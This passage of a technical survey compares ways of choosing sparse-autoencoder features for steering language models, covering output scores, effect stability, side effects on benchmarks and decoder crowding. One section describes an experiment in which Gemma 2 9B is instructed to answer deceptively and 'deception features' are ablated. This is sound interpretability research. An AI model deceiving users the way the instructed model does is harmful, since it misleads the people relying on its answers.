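where E is a component's contribution to the verdict, λ is the strength of the main signal, and "own" is what the component contributes without that signal. A negative γ marks a counterweight. Of the 81 components they could test, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. These were neurons and other directions taken from the model's weights, not dictionary features. For steering, the net fall of 7 is still the number that counts, because it is the change a user would see.

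The same work shows why setting an activation to zero isn't neutral. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. The midpoint, 4, doesn't indicate whether the statement is true or false. On the scale used in that work, an activation of 6 is a dose of +1, 4 is a dose of 0 and 2 is a dose of −1, so an activation of 0 is a dose of −2. Ablating the neuron to zero would push the model well past "false" when the aim was to remove the distinction.

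Dictionary features are zero on most tokens, so zero is a more natural value for them, but setting a feature to zero can still produce misleading results. To check for this, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces a feature's activation with random draws from the values it normally takes, either at every token or only where the feature fires. If a result appears with zeroing but disappears with these draws, the zeroing probably caused it.

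### Input scores and output scores

Full steering tests are slow, so Arad and colleagues looked for a quick way to find features worth testing. They first pass a feature's decoder direction through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, then take the list ℓ of the 20 tokens that score highest.

The input score measures whether the feature fires on those same tokens. They collect at least 20 sentences on which the feature fires strongly, take the token with the highest activation in each, and call the resulting set T. The score is the share of T that is also in ℓ:

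S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce them. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer with a coefficient of 10. Among the 20 tokens, they find the one the model now ranks highest, with rank r and probability p. With |V| tokens in the vocabulary,

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

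The rank has little effect in practice, because in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens even a rank of 1,000 lowers P by only 0.4%. On a neutral prompt, the unsteered term is close to zero, so the output score is roughly the probability of the highest-ranked token after steering. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, or a little over a day for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

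Of the two features described at the start, the "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, so it would pass a test of reading the input but fail a test of changing the output. The "hair" feature shows the opposite pattern, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and fell to near zero in the last third, where output scores rose. Both scores were low in the layers between. This pattern makes sense because early layers process the token the model has just read, while late layers prepare the next token, which is usually different.

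Arad and colleagues suggest that the few features that score high on both may be worse for steering despite their output scores. One such feature has "contact" at the top of its list, and steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, as if it had just read "contact". Because "lenses" is further down the same list, producing it counts towards the feature's output score, even though someone steering towards the idea of getting in touch would not get the text they wanted.

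Filtering by output score improved steering. Without a filter, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random gave no significant improvement. Late layers alone don't explain the gain, since features from those layers averaged about 0.8 before filtering. The test is partly circular, though, because the output score and the token count use the same list.

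### Filtered features on AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it is related to the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a text that fails completely on one gets zero. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

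| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Choosing features by their effect nearly doubled the score at layer 20 and raised it by about a fifth at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. That run is a fairer baseline than the lower scores in the original benchmark, 0.191 and 0.140, which they used when they described a two- to threefold improvement.

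The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the scores for prompting and ReFT-r1 cover the benchmark's full set. The higher average doesn't help a user who needs one of the discarded concepts. The gain from filtering was also inconsistent. At layer 20, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the score from 0.373 to 0.338, so differences of a few hundredths are probably noise.

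The result is still good evidence that many poor steering results came from picking features by the text that activates them. But prompting scored about twice as high as steering with a single feature, so such steering isn't a good substitute for a prompt. The case for steering is strongest where a prompt won't work, for example because the user can override it.

### Clouds of effects

An output score comes from one prompt, and a feature that works on that prompt may do something else in another context. Hoang and colleagues measured how much a feature's effect varies across contexts. They took features from dictionaries of about 65,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and for each feature collected up to 64 contexts where it fired. In each context they computed Δ, the vector of changes in every token's score when they removed the feature from the reconstruction. The set of these vectors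 is the feature's effect cloud.

To test whether the effects share a direction, they take the average cosine over all pairs of contexts:

C = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ cos(Δ_a, Δ_b)

where n is the number of contexts and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different contexts a and b. This is a measure of effect stability. C is 1 if every effect points the same way. A low value can have several causes. If three effects point along u and a fourth points along −u, three of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and three have −1, so C is 0 even though all four lie on one line. Hoang and colleagues therefore check next for a line with both signs, then for a few separate clusters of directions, and then for a space of a few dimensions that contains most of the cloud.

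The researchers expected the answer to depend on what the feature does. Value-like features carry a fixed piece of information, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. The researchers found the value-like features by searching for ones that can change which country the model says a city is in. The pointer-like features fired on at least 90% of the examples of a copying, labelling, rule-following or translation task.

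| Features | Number | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three dictionary designs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

The value-like rows leave out features with fewer than eight usable contexts. The pointer-like row counts a feature once for each task that selected it.

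Features rarely pushed the output in one consistent direction in any of the tests. This is almost inevitable for pointer-like features, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to make different tokens more likely each time, and the selection rule favoured features that fire whatever the answer is. These features include the nine whose removal cut accuracy to 18.4%, so a group of features can be essential to a task even when its members give no fixed direction for steering it.

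The result for value-like features is more surprising, but they may still steer well, because C compares the changes in all tokens' scores and a user may care about only one. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the score of "France" by 3 and also changes the other tokens' scores by a vector of length 4, in an unrelated direction each time. Every effect then has length 5, and the cosine between any two is 9/25, or 0.36, even though the effect on "France" is always the same. The low cosine is still a sign of side effects, which in this example are larger than the intended change and differ between contexts.

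The results may also depend on the layer. Layer 12 is in the middle of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, where Arad and colleagues found low output scores. Consistent effects may be more common in later layers, which Hoang and colleagues didn't test. Many features, including 159 of the 239 pointer-like ones, also got no clear classification. The practical lesson is to test a feature in several contexts like those where it will be used, and to look at the spread of its effects as well as the average.

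### Good matches that never fire

A feature's decoder direction can match a concept almost perfectly even though the feature never fires on it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measures how often this happens in a tiny artificial network where the right answers are known. The network is trained to reconstruct 32 inputs after compressing them into 8 dimensions. It represents 22 of them well and drops the other ten. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 features on the network's activity and paired each of the 22 inputs with the feature whose decoder direction matched it best.

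For each pair, Bal switched on that input alone, ablated the feature and computed

specificity = drop in the target output / average change in the other outputs

The median was 168.8 in a good dictionary with four features active at a time, and exactly zero in a deliberately degraded one with 13 active. Ablation had no effect for 17 of the 22 pairs because, in each case, the feature never fired in 500 samples containing its input.

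Bal's summary describes this 77% as a share of the features that passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90. Only one of the 17 passed, with a cosine of 0.92. The other 16 were poor matches, so their failure is less surprising. When Bal retrained everything with stricter control over the computation, the same settings gave a dictionary in which 18 of the 22 inputs had a match above 0.90. Of those 18 features, 3 never fired on their input. In the good dictionary, 2 of the 22 features never fired on their input, and both had cosines above 0.999.

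Those features failed despite near-perfect matches because Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine. Suppose the network stores one input along (1, 0) and another along (−1, 0), which is an efficient way to fit two inputs that are rarely on together. The dictionary learns one feature with the direction (1, 0). Since activations can't be negative, the feature fires for the first input and stays at zero for the second, yet it counts as a perfect match for both. Keeping the sign would expose the problem without any ablation.

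The same feature can still steer the second input, with a negative coefficient. Bal found five such cases across the two dictionaries, with steering specificities of 143 to 310 and ablation effects of exactly zero. Monitoring with these features would miss the input every time, even though steering with them would be precise. Bal uses ablation as a test of reading because ablating a feature can only have an effect where the feature fires. But the share of samples on which the feature fires answers the monitoring question more directly, and measuring it takes almost no computation.

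These numbers come from a very easy case and probably won't carry over to language models. Bal ran the same audit on a published dictionary for GPT-2, using 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that contain it and eight that don't. Only seven concepts had a match above a lowered standard of 0.5, and one of the seven matched features never fired on its concept. One failure in seven is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 58%. The median specificity was 1.63 for ablation and 2.23 for steering, so these edits changed their target concept only about twice as much as the other concepts.

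### Alignment with a probe

Another common shortcut is to train a linear probe for a concept and pick the features whose decoder directions align best with it. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the model uses those features. They told Gemma 2 9B to respond deceptively to factual statements and used a probe that separates true statements from false ones at layer 20. They first ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features by |w · d_i|, where w is the probe's direction and d_i is the decoder direction of feature i. They then ranked the features by how strongly a small change in each one's activation would shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10 and shared 2 of their top 16 features.

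They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's reading.

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% to 6.8% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
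| Random | 0.7% to 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features that were high on both rankings flipped about twice as many answers as removing the best-aligned features, but moved the probe only a third as much. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The larger effect on answers wasn't due to a larger disturbance, because removing the features high on both rankings took away 5.7% of the activity's length, compared with 13.9% for the best-aligned features. Every answer was still "True" or "False", so the output wasn't breaking down.

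The random sets are a weak control here. Most features are inactive on any one token, so ablating 16 at random removes almost nothing. A control set of equally active features, like those Hoang and colleagues used, would have been a fairer test. The comparison between the shared and best-aligned sets doesn't have this problem.

Sensitivity alone did poorly because it ignores how much there is to remove. To a first approximation, ablating feature i changes the model's preference by

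−f_i × ∂M/∂f_i

where M is the score for "True" minus the score for "False". A feature with a sensitivity of 2 and an activation of 0.1 changes M by 0.2, while one with a sensitivity of 0.5 and an activation of 4 changes it by 2. The first row of the table supports this. Those features came from a procedure that weighs each feature's alignment by its activation, without using sensitivity at all, and they had nearly the same effect as removing the whole direction. So the probe did contain useful information about what drives the answer, and the mistake was to rank features by direction alone.

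Statistical association can be much more misleading. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the measured effect of steering a feature with a coefficient that links the feature's activation to the model's answer. For features chosen by their coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the steering effect, and it had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the task.

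An edit can flip many answers without having the effect its label implies. In a run on 800 statements, ablating the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Someone removing these "deception features" to make the model honest would have seen a strong, consistent effect on its answers but made it slightly less accurate. Ablating more features didn't steadily increase the flip rate, which peaked at 31% with 96 features and dropped to 10% with 126 because the last ones pushed in the opposite direction. These results come from one probe, one layer and one model, but they show why a test should specify the direction of the expected effect and sweep the number of ablated features as well as the coefficient.

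## Which tests predict a clean intervention

A clean intervention has the intended effect and few others. Researchers measure this through at least five outcomes:

- Steering success is how far the output moves towards the intended concept or behaviour.
- The coefficient needed is the smallest one that produces a fixed amount of that change.
- Effect stability is how similar in direction the feature's effect is from one context to another.
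- Collateral spread is how many other features move when the feature is steered.
- Loss of general ability is how much worse the model gets at unrelated tasks.

A feature can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. For example, steering with a small coefficient might make a model refuse nearly every dangerous request in every context, but also make it fail half the maths problems it used to solve. The intervention would then be too damaging to use. A test that predicts steering success may therefore not predict whether the intervention is clean.

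### What steering costs in general ability

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that steering had a large drawback. They trained a TopK dictionary of 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and looked for features that fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They clamped the best one, holding its activation at a fixed high value, and kept the reconstruction error in place. For comparison, they tried an ordinary safety instruction in the prompt.

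| Measure | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. At a clamp value of 12, the model lost about three quarters of its lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the drop. The steered model chose option C far more often than the others.

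Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy also lowered the benchmark scores, in some cases by more than steering for refusal did, so the drop isn't specific to refusal. One answer steered this way contained the false claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a check on Llama 3.1 8B, steering for refusal cut the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports more encouraging results for small steering factors. Its experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet used 29 features related to social bias and politics, with factors from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy stayed close to normal for all 29 features between −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range.

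Steering within the safe range still had side effects. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. A normal MMLU score therefore doesn't show that an edit affected only its target.

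Measurements from 2025 and 2026 also vary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma 3 12B with each of the three top-ranked features for a set of reasoning problems, at the same strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. GPQA questions have four options, so the first two results are below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, which is a different problem from knowing less science.

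The dictionary's design may matter too. *AbsTopK* (2025) found that steering with ordinary dictionaries made Qwen and Gemma models safer but lowered their MMLU scores, and that a design allowing negative activations lowered the scores less. In *YaPO* (2026), steering vectors trained for cultural adaptation left MMLU scores near their unsteered level. Those vectors combine many features and were trained on the task, so they don't show that steering with a single feature can be as harmless.

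The best-supported predictor of lost ability is steering strength. But the three features in Gemma 3 12B reduced ability by very different amounts at the same strength, so a test that could identify the harmless ones in advance would be valuable. The studies below compare their tests with the other four outcomes, not with lost ability.

### Explanation scores and steering success

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries with better explanation scores are also better for steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 features each, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each dictionary, they averaged the explanation scores of 1,000 features, then steered with 100 of those features and scored the results on the AxBench scale of 0 to 2.

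They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient, which considers every pair of dictionaries. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, this means the dictionary with the higher explanation score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

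The link depended on sparsity. The coefficient was 0.54 among the 15 dictionaries with about 50 active features per token, but there was no reliable link among those with 160 or more. The coefficient also varied between models, from 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 3B.

These figures are for whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether better-explained features within a dictionary steer better. Jedryszek and Crook provide some evidence on that. In their ordinary dictionary for Pythia-70M, the rank correlation between explanation score and steering success was only 0.060. In the dictionary they trained with a penalty on the weights, it was 0.144. An explanation score 0.1 higher went with a steering success rate about one percentage point higher in the ordinary dictionary and four points higher in the penalised one.

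Even the second correlation is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.0007 matches a calculation that treats 555 results as separate observations. But those results came from 185 features tried on three prompts each, and the three results for a feature share one explanation score. With 185 observations, a correlation of 0.144 would have a p-value of about 0.05.

The weak link between explanation scores and steering may partly reflect the kind of explanation used, since most scores test where a feature fires, not what it adds. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labelled features by a different method from Neuronpedia's. With the new labels, steering matched the AxBench result for LoRA, which adds a small set of trained weights to a model. The weak link is therefore evidence against using the usual labels to choose features for steering, but not against labels in general.

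### Choosing features by their effect on the next token

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to find features that steer well. They amplify one feature and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. If p_j is the probability of token j, and the sum covers the k most likely tokens, token confidence is

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

and the change caused by the feature is

ΔC_k = C_k(amplified) − C_k(original)

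They rank features by the absolute value of ΔC_k. For example, when k is 2 and the two most likely tokens each have a probability of 0.5, C_k is 0.69. If amplifying a feature changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, C_k rises to 1.20, so ΔC_k is 0.51.

In this example, C_k went up when the model became more certain, although Wang and colleagues describe a lower value as higher confidence. C_k can also go up when the model becomes less certain, because probability moves to tokens outside the top k. The sign is therefore hard to interpret, but the ranking doesn't use it.

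A more practical limitation is that the measure doesn't account for which tokens changed. If a feature replaced two equally likely tokens with two different ones, ΔC_k would be zero even though the output had changed completely. A feature that made the model certain of an irrelevant word would have a high value. Someone still has to check that the feature changes the output in the intended way.

Selecting by this measure did improve steering:

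| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score, but the averages in their table imply smaller gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The larger figure may be an average of the percentage gains for individual dictionaries, which can be very large when the starting score is low. They also tried several subsets of features for each dictionary and kept the one that steered best, which probably overstates the method's benefit. Still, on all three models, both ways of selecting by output did better than using all the features.

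After this selection, Wang and colleagues found almost no link with explanation scores (coefficient −0.069, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features.

That conclusion goes too far, because the −0.069 relates explanation scores to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score after selection. Suppose one dictionary has an explanation score of 0.9 and selection raises its steering score from 0.2 to 0.4. Another has an explanation score of 0.8 and goes from 0.1 to 0.2. Both gain 100%, but the better-explained dictionary still steers twice as well. The result shows that explanation scores don't predict how much a dictionary will gain from selecting its features, but it leaves open whether well-explained features steer better among those selected.

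### Predicting side effects from weights and activations

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict effect stability and collateral spread before steering. For each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B), Duan took 300 features from a dictionary and added each feature's decoder direction, with a coefficient of 1, at the last token of short passages. The feature fired strongly in some passages and weakly or not at all in others, and some passages were chosen at random.

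Let Δ_i be the vector of changes in all the tokens' scores in context i, and let Δ̄ be the average of these vectors over n contexts. Duan's main measure of effect stability is

S = (1/n) Σ |cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)|

A second version drops the absolute value, so that effects in the opposite direction lower the score. Both versions compare each effect with the average effect, whereas Hoang and colleagues compared each pair of effects, so stability figures from the two studies are not comparable. For example, two effects of equal length at right angles have an average pairwise cosine of 0, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with their average, so S is 0.71. With 100 such effects, all at right angles to one another, S would be 0.1.

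For collateral spread, Duan watched a fixed set of frequently active features in a later layer and counted those whose activation changed by more than 0.05. The main measure divides this count by the size of the change in the output:

collateral per effect = average number of features moved / average ‖Δ_i‖

Dividing the number of later features moved by the size of the output change makes strong and weak features easier to compare, but it can also give a better score to a feature that does more damage. Suppose one feature moves 12 later features and changes the output by 4, for a score of 3. Another also moves 12 and makes the same useful change, but adds unwanted changes that bring the total output change to 6. Its score is 2, so it looks cleaner. Some of the later features that move may also be part of the intended effect, since a model steered towards France should activate features related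 to Paris.

Duan's predictors come from four kinds of information:

- the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, the cosine between them, and decoder crowding
- how often and how strongly the feature fires
- which other features fire alongside it
- how strongly its decoder direction would push each token's score if it went straight to the output

The main model leaves out how strongly the feature fires, to check that the other statistics aren't just proxies for it. Duan fitted a linear model on four fifths of the features, used it to predict the side effects of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every feature had a prediction. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects. The second column gives the average improvement over predictions from firing frequency alone.

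| Model | Improvement over frequency | Effect stability (signed version) | Number of features moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.390 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.421 | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.193 | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.451 | 0.447 | 0.631 |

The improvement is averaged over eight measures, four of which are versions of effect stability. Firing frequency was a poor predictor. In GPT-2, its predictions correlated at 0.12 with stability and at about zero with the number of features moved.

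No single statistic was the best predictor in every model. In GPT-2, crowded features tended to move more of the later features (correlation 0.466). In Pythia, crowded features tended to have less stable effects (correlation −0.360), but the total size of the direct push on the tokens' scores best predicted how many features moved. It was also the best predictor in Llama. In Gemma, the length of the encoder direction best predicted stability.

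The Llama result is harder to interpret because the decoder directions in that dictionary differ in length, so a coefficient of 1 adds a longer vector for some features than for others. Decoder length had a correlation of 0.727 with the size of the effect. Some features may have changed more of the others only because the vector added for them was longer.

### Whether the predictions help someone choose a feature

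After fitting the model on some features, Duan ranked others by predicted stability and collateral, then steered the best and worst groups on new passages. The groups had similar predicted effect sizes. In the table, higher stability and lower collateral are better.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean and messy | Collateral per effect, predicted clean and messy | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
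| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281 | Collateral |

Only GPT-2 improved on both outcomes, but its collateral result isn't statistically significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and it weakened when Duan doubled the coefficient. The clearest practical gain was in Llama, where collateral per unit of effect was about a quarter lower in the predicted-clean group.

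Comparing the best group with the worst also exaggerates the benefit of these predictions, because without them someone would pick features more or less at random. In GPT-2, the predicted-clean group's stability advantage over a random group was 0.032, less than half its 0.071 advantage over the messy group. In Gemma, the predicted-clean group had a collateral of 0.433 and the random group had 0.434, so the predictions helped avoid the worst features but were no better than chance at finding good ones.

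In Gemma and Llama, even the features predicted to be clean had low stability, pushing the output in very different directions from one context to another. This fits the finding by Hoang and colleagues that features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B rarely have one consistent effect. The cleanest available feature may therefore still not be clean enough to use.

The best predictors also change from model to model, so for each new dictionary someone has to steer a sample of features, measure the results and fit a predictive model before predicting the rest. That could save time for a dictionary with 100,000 features, but someone with three candidates can test them all directly. When Duan switched to a wider Llama dictionary, the fitted model still predicted results better than firing frequency did, but using its predictions to select features helped less consistently.

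### Crowded features can need smaller coefficients

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested instead whether decoder crowding predicts the coefficient a feature needs. They chose features that fired more on unsafe requests than on neutral text, and kept those that changed the model's output when amplified. They steered with each one on 100 unsafe requests, using coefficients from 0.25 to 20. The coefficient needed was the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

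Crowding is the mean cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours. A negative correlation means more crowded features needed smaller coefficients.

| Model, layer and dictionary size | Features that reached the target | Correlation among those | Correlation among all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 16,000 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 65,000 | 89 of 100 | −0.435 | −0.394 |
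| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22, 16,000 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, 16,000 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36, 16,000 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15, 131,000 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23, 131,000 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18, 33,000 | 98 of 113 | about 0.01 | 0.275 |

The last column is the better guide for choosing a feature, because nobody knows in advance which features will reach the target. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, including the features that failed to reach it cuts the correlation by more than half. On Qwen3-8B the direction reverses, because the features that failed tended to be crowded. At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, which isn't in the table, there was no reliable link, and steering often made the text incoherent.

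The correlations also only concern how features rank. Khan and colleagues couldn't predict the coefficient itself with any accuracy, so crowding can suggest which features to try first but not what value to use. Their coefficients also aren't directly comparable with Duan's. Khan and colleagues attribute the failure at layer 24 to the length of the model's activity there, which was about 188 compared with 75 at layer 22 and made the same coefficient push about 2.5 times as hard.

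The study also leaves unclear how specific the effect is to refusal. All 300 Llama features and almost all the Gemma 2 9B features at layer 20 reached the target, possibly because a strong enough push in many directions makes these models refuse more. Steering with random directions of the same length would have tested this, but the study's controls only shuffled or removed the predictors. The refusal counter also adds some noise because it matches set phrases, and it missed 42.5% of the refusals in a check. Khan and colleagues think this made the correlations look weaker than they are.

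### When crowding helps and when it hurts

Crowding can make a feature both easier to steer and messier. Adding a decoder direction with coefficient α also moves the activity along a neighbour's direction by

α × c

where c is the cosine between the two directions, both of length 1. With a coefficient of 8 and a cosine of 0.5, the push along the neighbour is 4. With a cosine of 0.1, it is only 0.8. If the neighbour's encoder direction matches its decoder direction and its threshold is 3, the first push could turn it on from zero and the second could not.

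The crowded feature may need a coefficient smaller than 8, however. At a coefficient of 3, the push along its neighbour is 1.5, down from 4 at a coefficient of 8. That is still more than the 0.8 from the isolated feature at a coefficient of 8. A crowded feature disturbs its neighbour less than an isolated one only if the coefficient falls by a larger factor than the cosine rises.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the smaller dictionary had 23 features that needed a coefficient of 2, 39 that needed 3, 25 that needed 5 and one that needed 10. The cosine with the nearest neighbour averaged 0.392, with a standard deviation of 0.143. As a rough estimate of the spread, a feature one standard deviation above the average has a cosine of 0.535, which is 2.15 times the 0.249 of a feature one standard deviation below.

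The nearest-neighbour cosine correlated at −0.299 with the coefficient needed. Assuming a linear relation between the cosine and the logarithm of the coefficient, the more crowded feature needs a coefficient about 20% smaller. Its push along the nearest neighbour is then 0.8 × 2.15, or about 1.7 times that of the less crowded feature. The smaller coefficient therefore probably doesn't offset the extra overlap in this setting. It may come closer to doing so in Gemma 2 9B, where the correlation was stronger.

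In GPT-2, Duan steered every feature with the same coefficient, and crowded features moved more of the other features. If a user turned each feature up only as far as necessary, the crowded ones would get smaller coefficients and the gap would shrink, though by this estimate it might not disappear.

A push along a neighbouring feature may help to produce the intended behaviour, so it isn't always a side effect. Khan and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma 2 9B. The neighbours of features that were easy to steer were about 3.4 times as well aligned with the average direction of the selected refusal features as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. The comparison is somewhat circular, because a large cluster among the selected features would pull that average towards itself.

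*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) provides more direct evidence from adding neighbours deliberately. The method starts with the features that differ most between examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, adds some of their closest neighbours, and weights each neighbour by its cosine similarity to the original features. The total number of features stays the same.

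On Llama 2 7B, this raised the success rate at making text less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3% with one way of choosing the original features. On Gemma 2 2B, the same comparison showed a rise from 73.77% to 73.79%. The gains were usually small, but the text stayed almost as fluent. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to feature splitting, because steering with only some of the split features misses part of the concept.

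Whether crowding is good or bad depends on what the neighbouring features represent. If a refusal feature's neighbours represent other ways of declining a request, amplifying them too probably helps. If they represent medical vocabulary or criminal law, the model may start refusing harmless questions about those subjects. Checking what the nearest ten or so neighbours represent and what they do when amplified is more informative than the crowding figure alone.

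Crowding might also reduce the loss of general ability. If the loss depends mainly on the total size of the push, a feature that works at a smaller coefficient could do less harm even though it moves more of its neighbours. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, but they propose doing so both at the smallest coefficient that works for each feature and at one low coefficient shared by all, which would separate the two effects of crowding.

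### Whether reproducible features steer more cleanly

Features that return after retraining may steer more cleanly than those that depend on the seed, but the evidence so far is indirect. When Jedryszek and Crook added the penalty on the weights, the share of live features that passed the strict matching test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering success also roughly doubled among features with valid explanations, but the penalty had left most of the dictionary's features dead.

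Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer live features. An ordinary dictionary trained with about 1,700 features might have done as well, but they didn't try one. They had expected the penalty to spread the decoder directions further apart, but at the sparsity level where they tested steering, the average overlap between live features was almost the same with the penalty (0.042) as without it (0.043). They suggest that removing redundant features reduced interference during steering, but they measured steering success, not collateral spread or general ability.

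A direct test would measure each feature's reappearance rate, steer the feature at the smallest coefficient that works, and compare the rate with the side effects. Jedryszek and Crook compared whole dictionaries, and the features they steered in one had no counterparts in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable features as groups, removing each group to measure how much the model relies on it. Amplifying a feature that the model relies on heavily could cause few side effects or many.

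Other results even suggest that reproducible features could be messier. Lim and colleagues found that crowded features return more often in Pythia models, and Duan found that crowded features have less stable effects in Pythia-70M. But two correlations don't settle a third. If a is the correlation between reappearance and crowding, and b is the correlation between crowding and side effects, the correlation between reappearance and side effects can lie anywhere in the range

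ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.466, the correlation between reappearance rate and clean edits could be anywhere from about −0.53 to 1.00, so reproducible features could be cleaner to edit, messier or no different. Until someone measures this correlation, a high reappearance rate is no reason to expect a clean edit.

### How strong the evidence is for each test

The ratings below apply only to steering.

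| Test | Outcome | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | Effect stability and collateral spread | Duan: correlations of −0.05 to 0.14 with the main measures in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma | Very weak |
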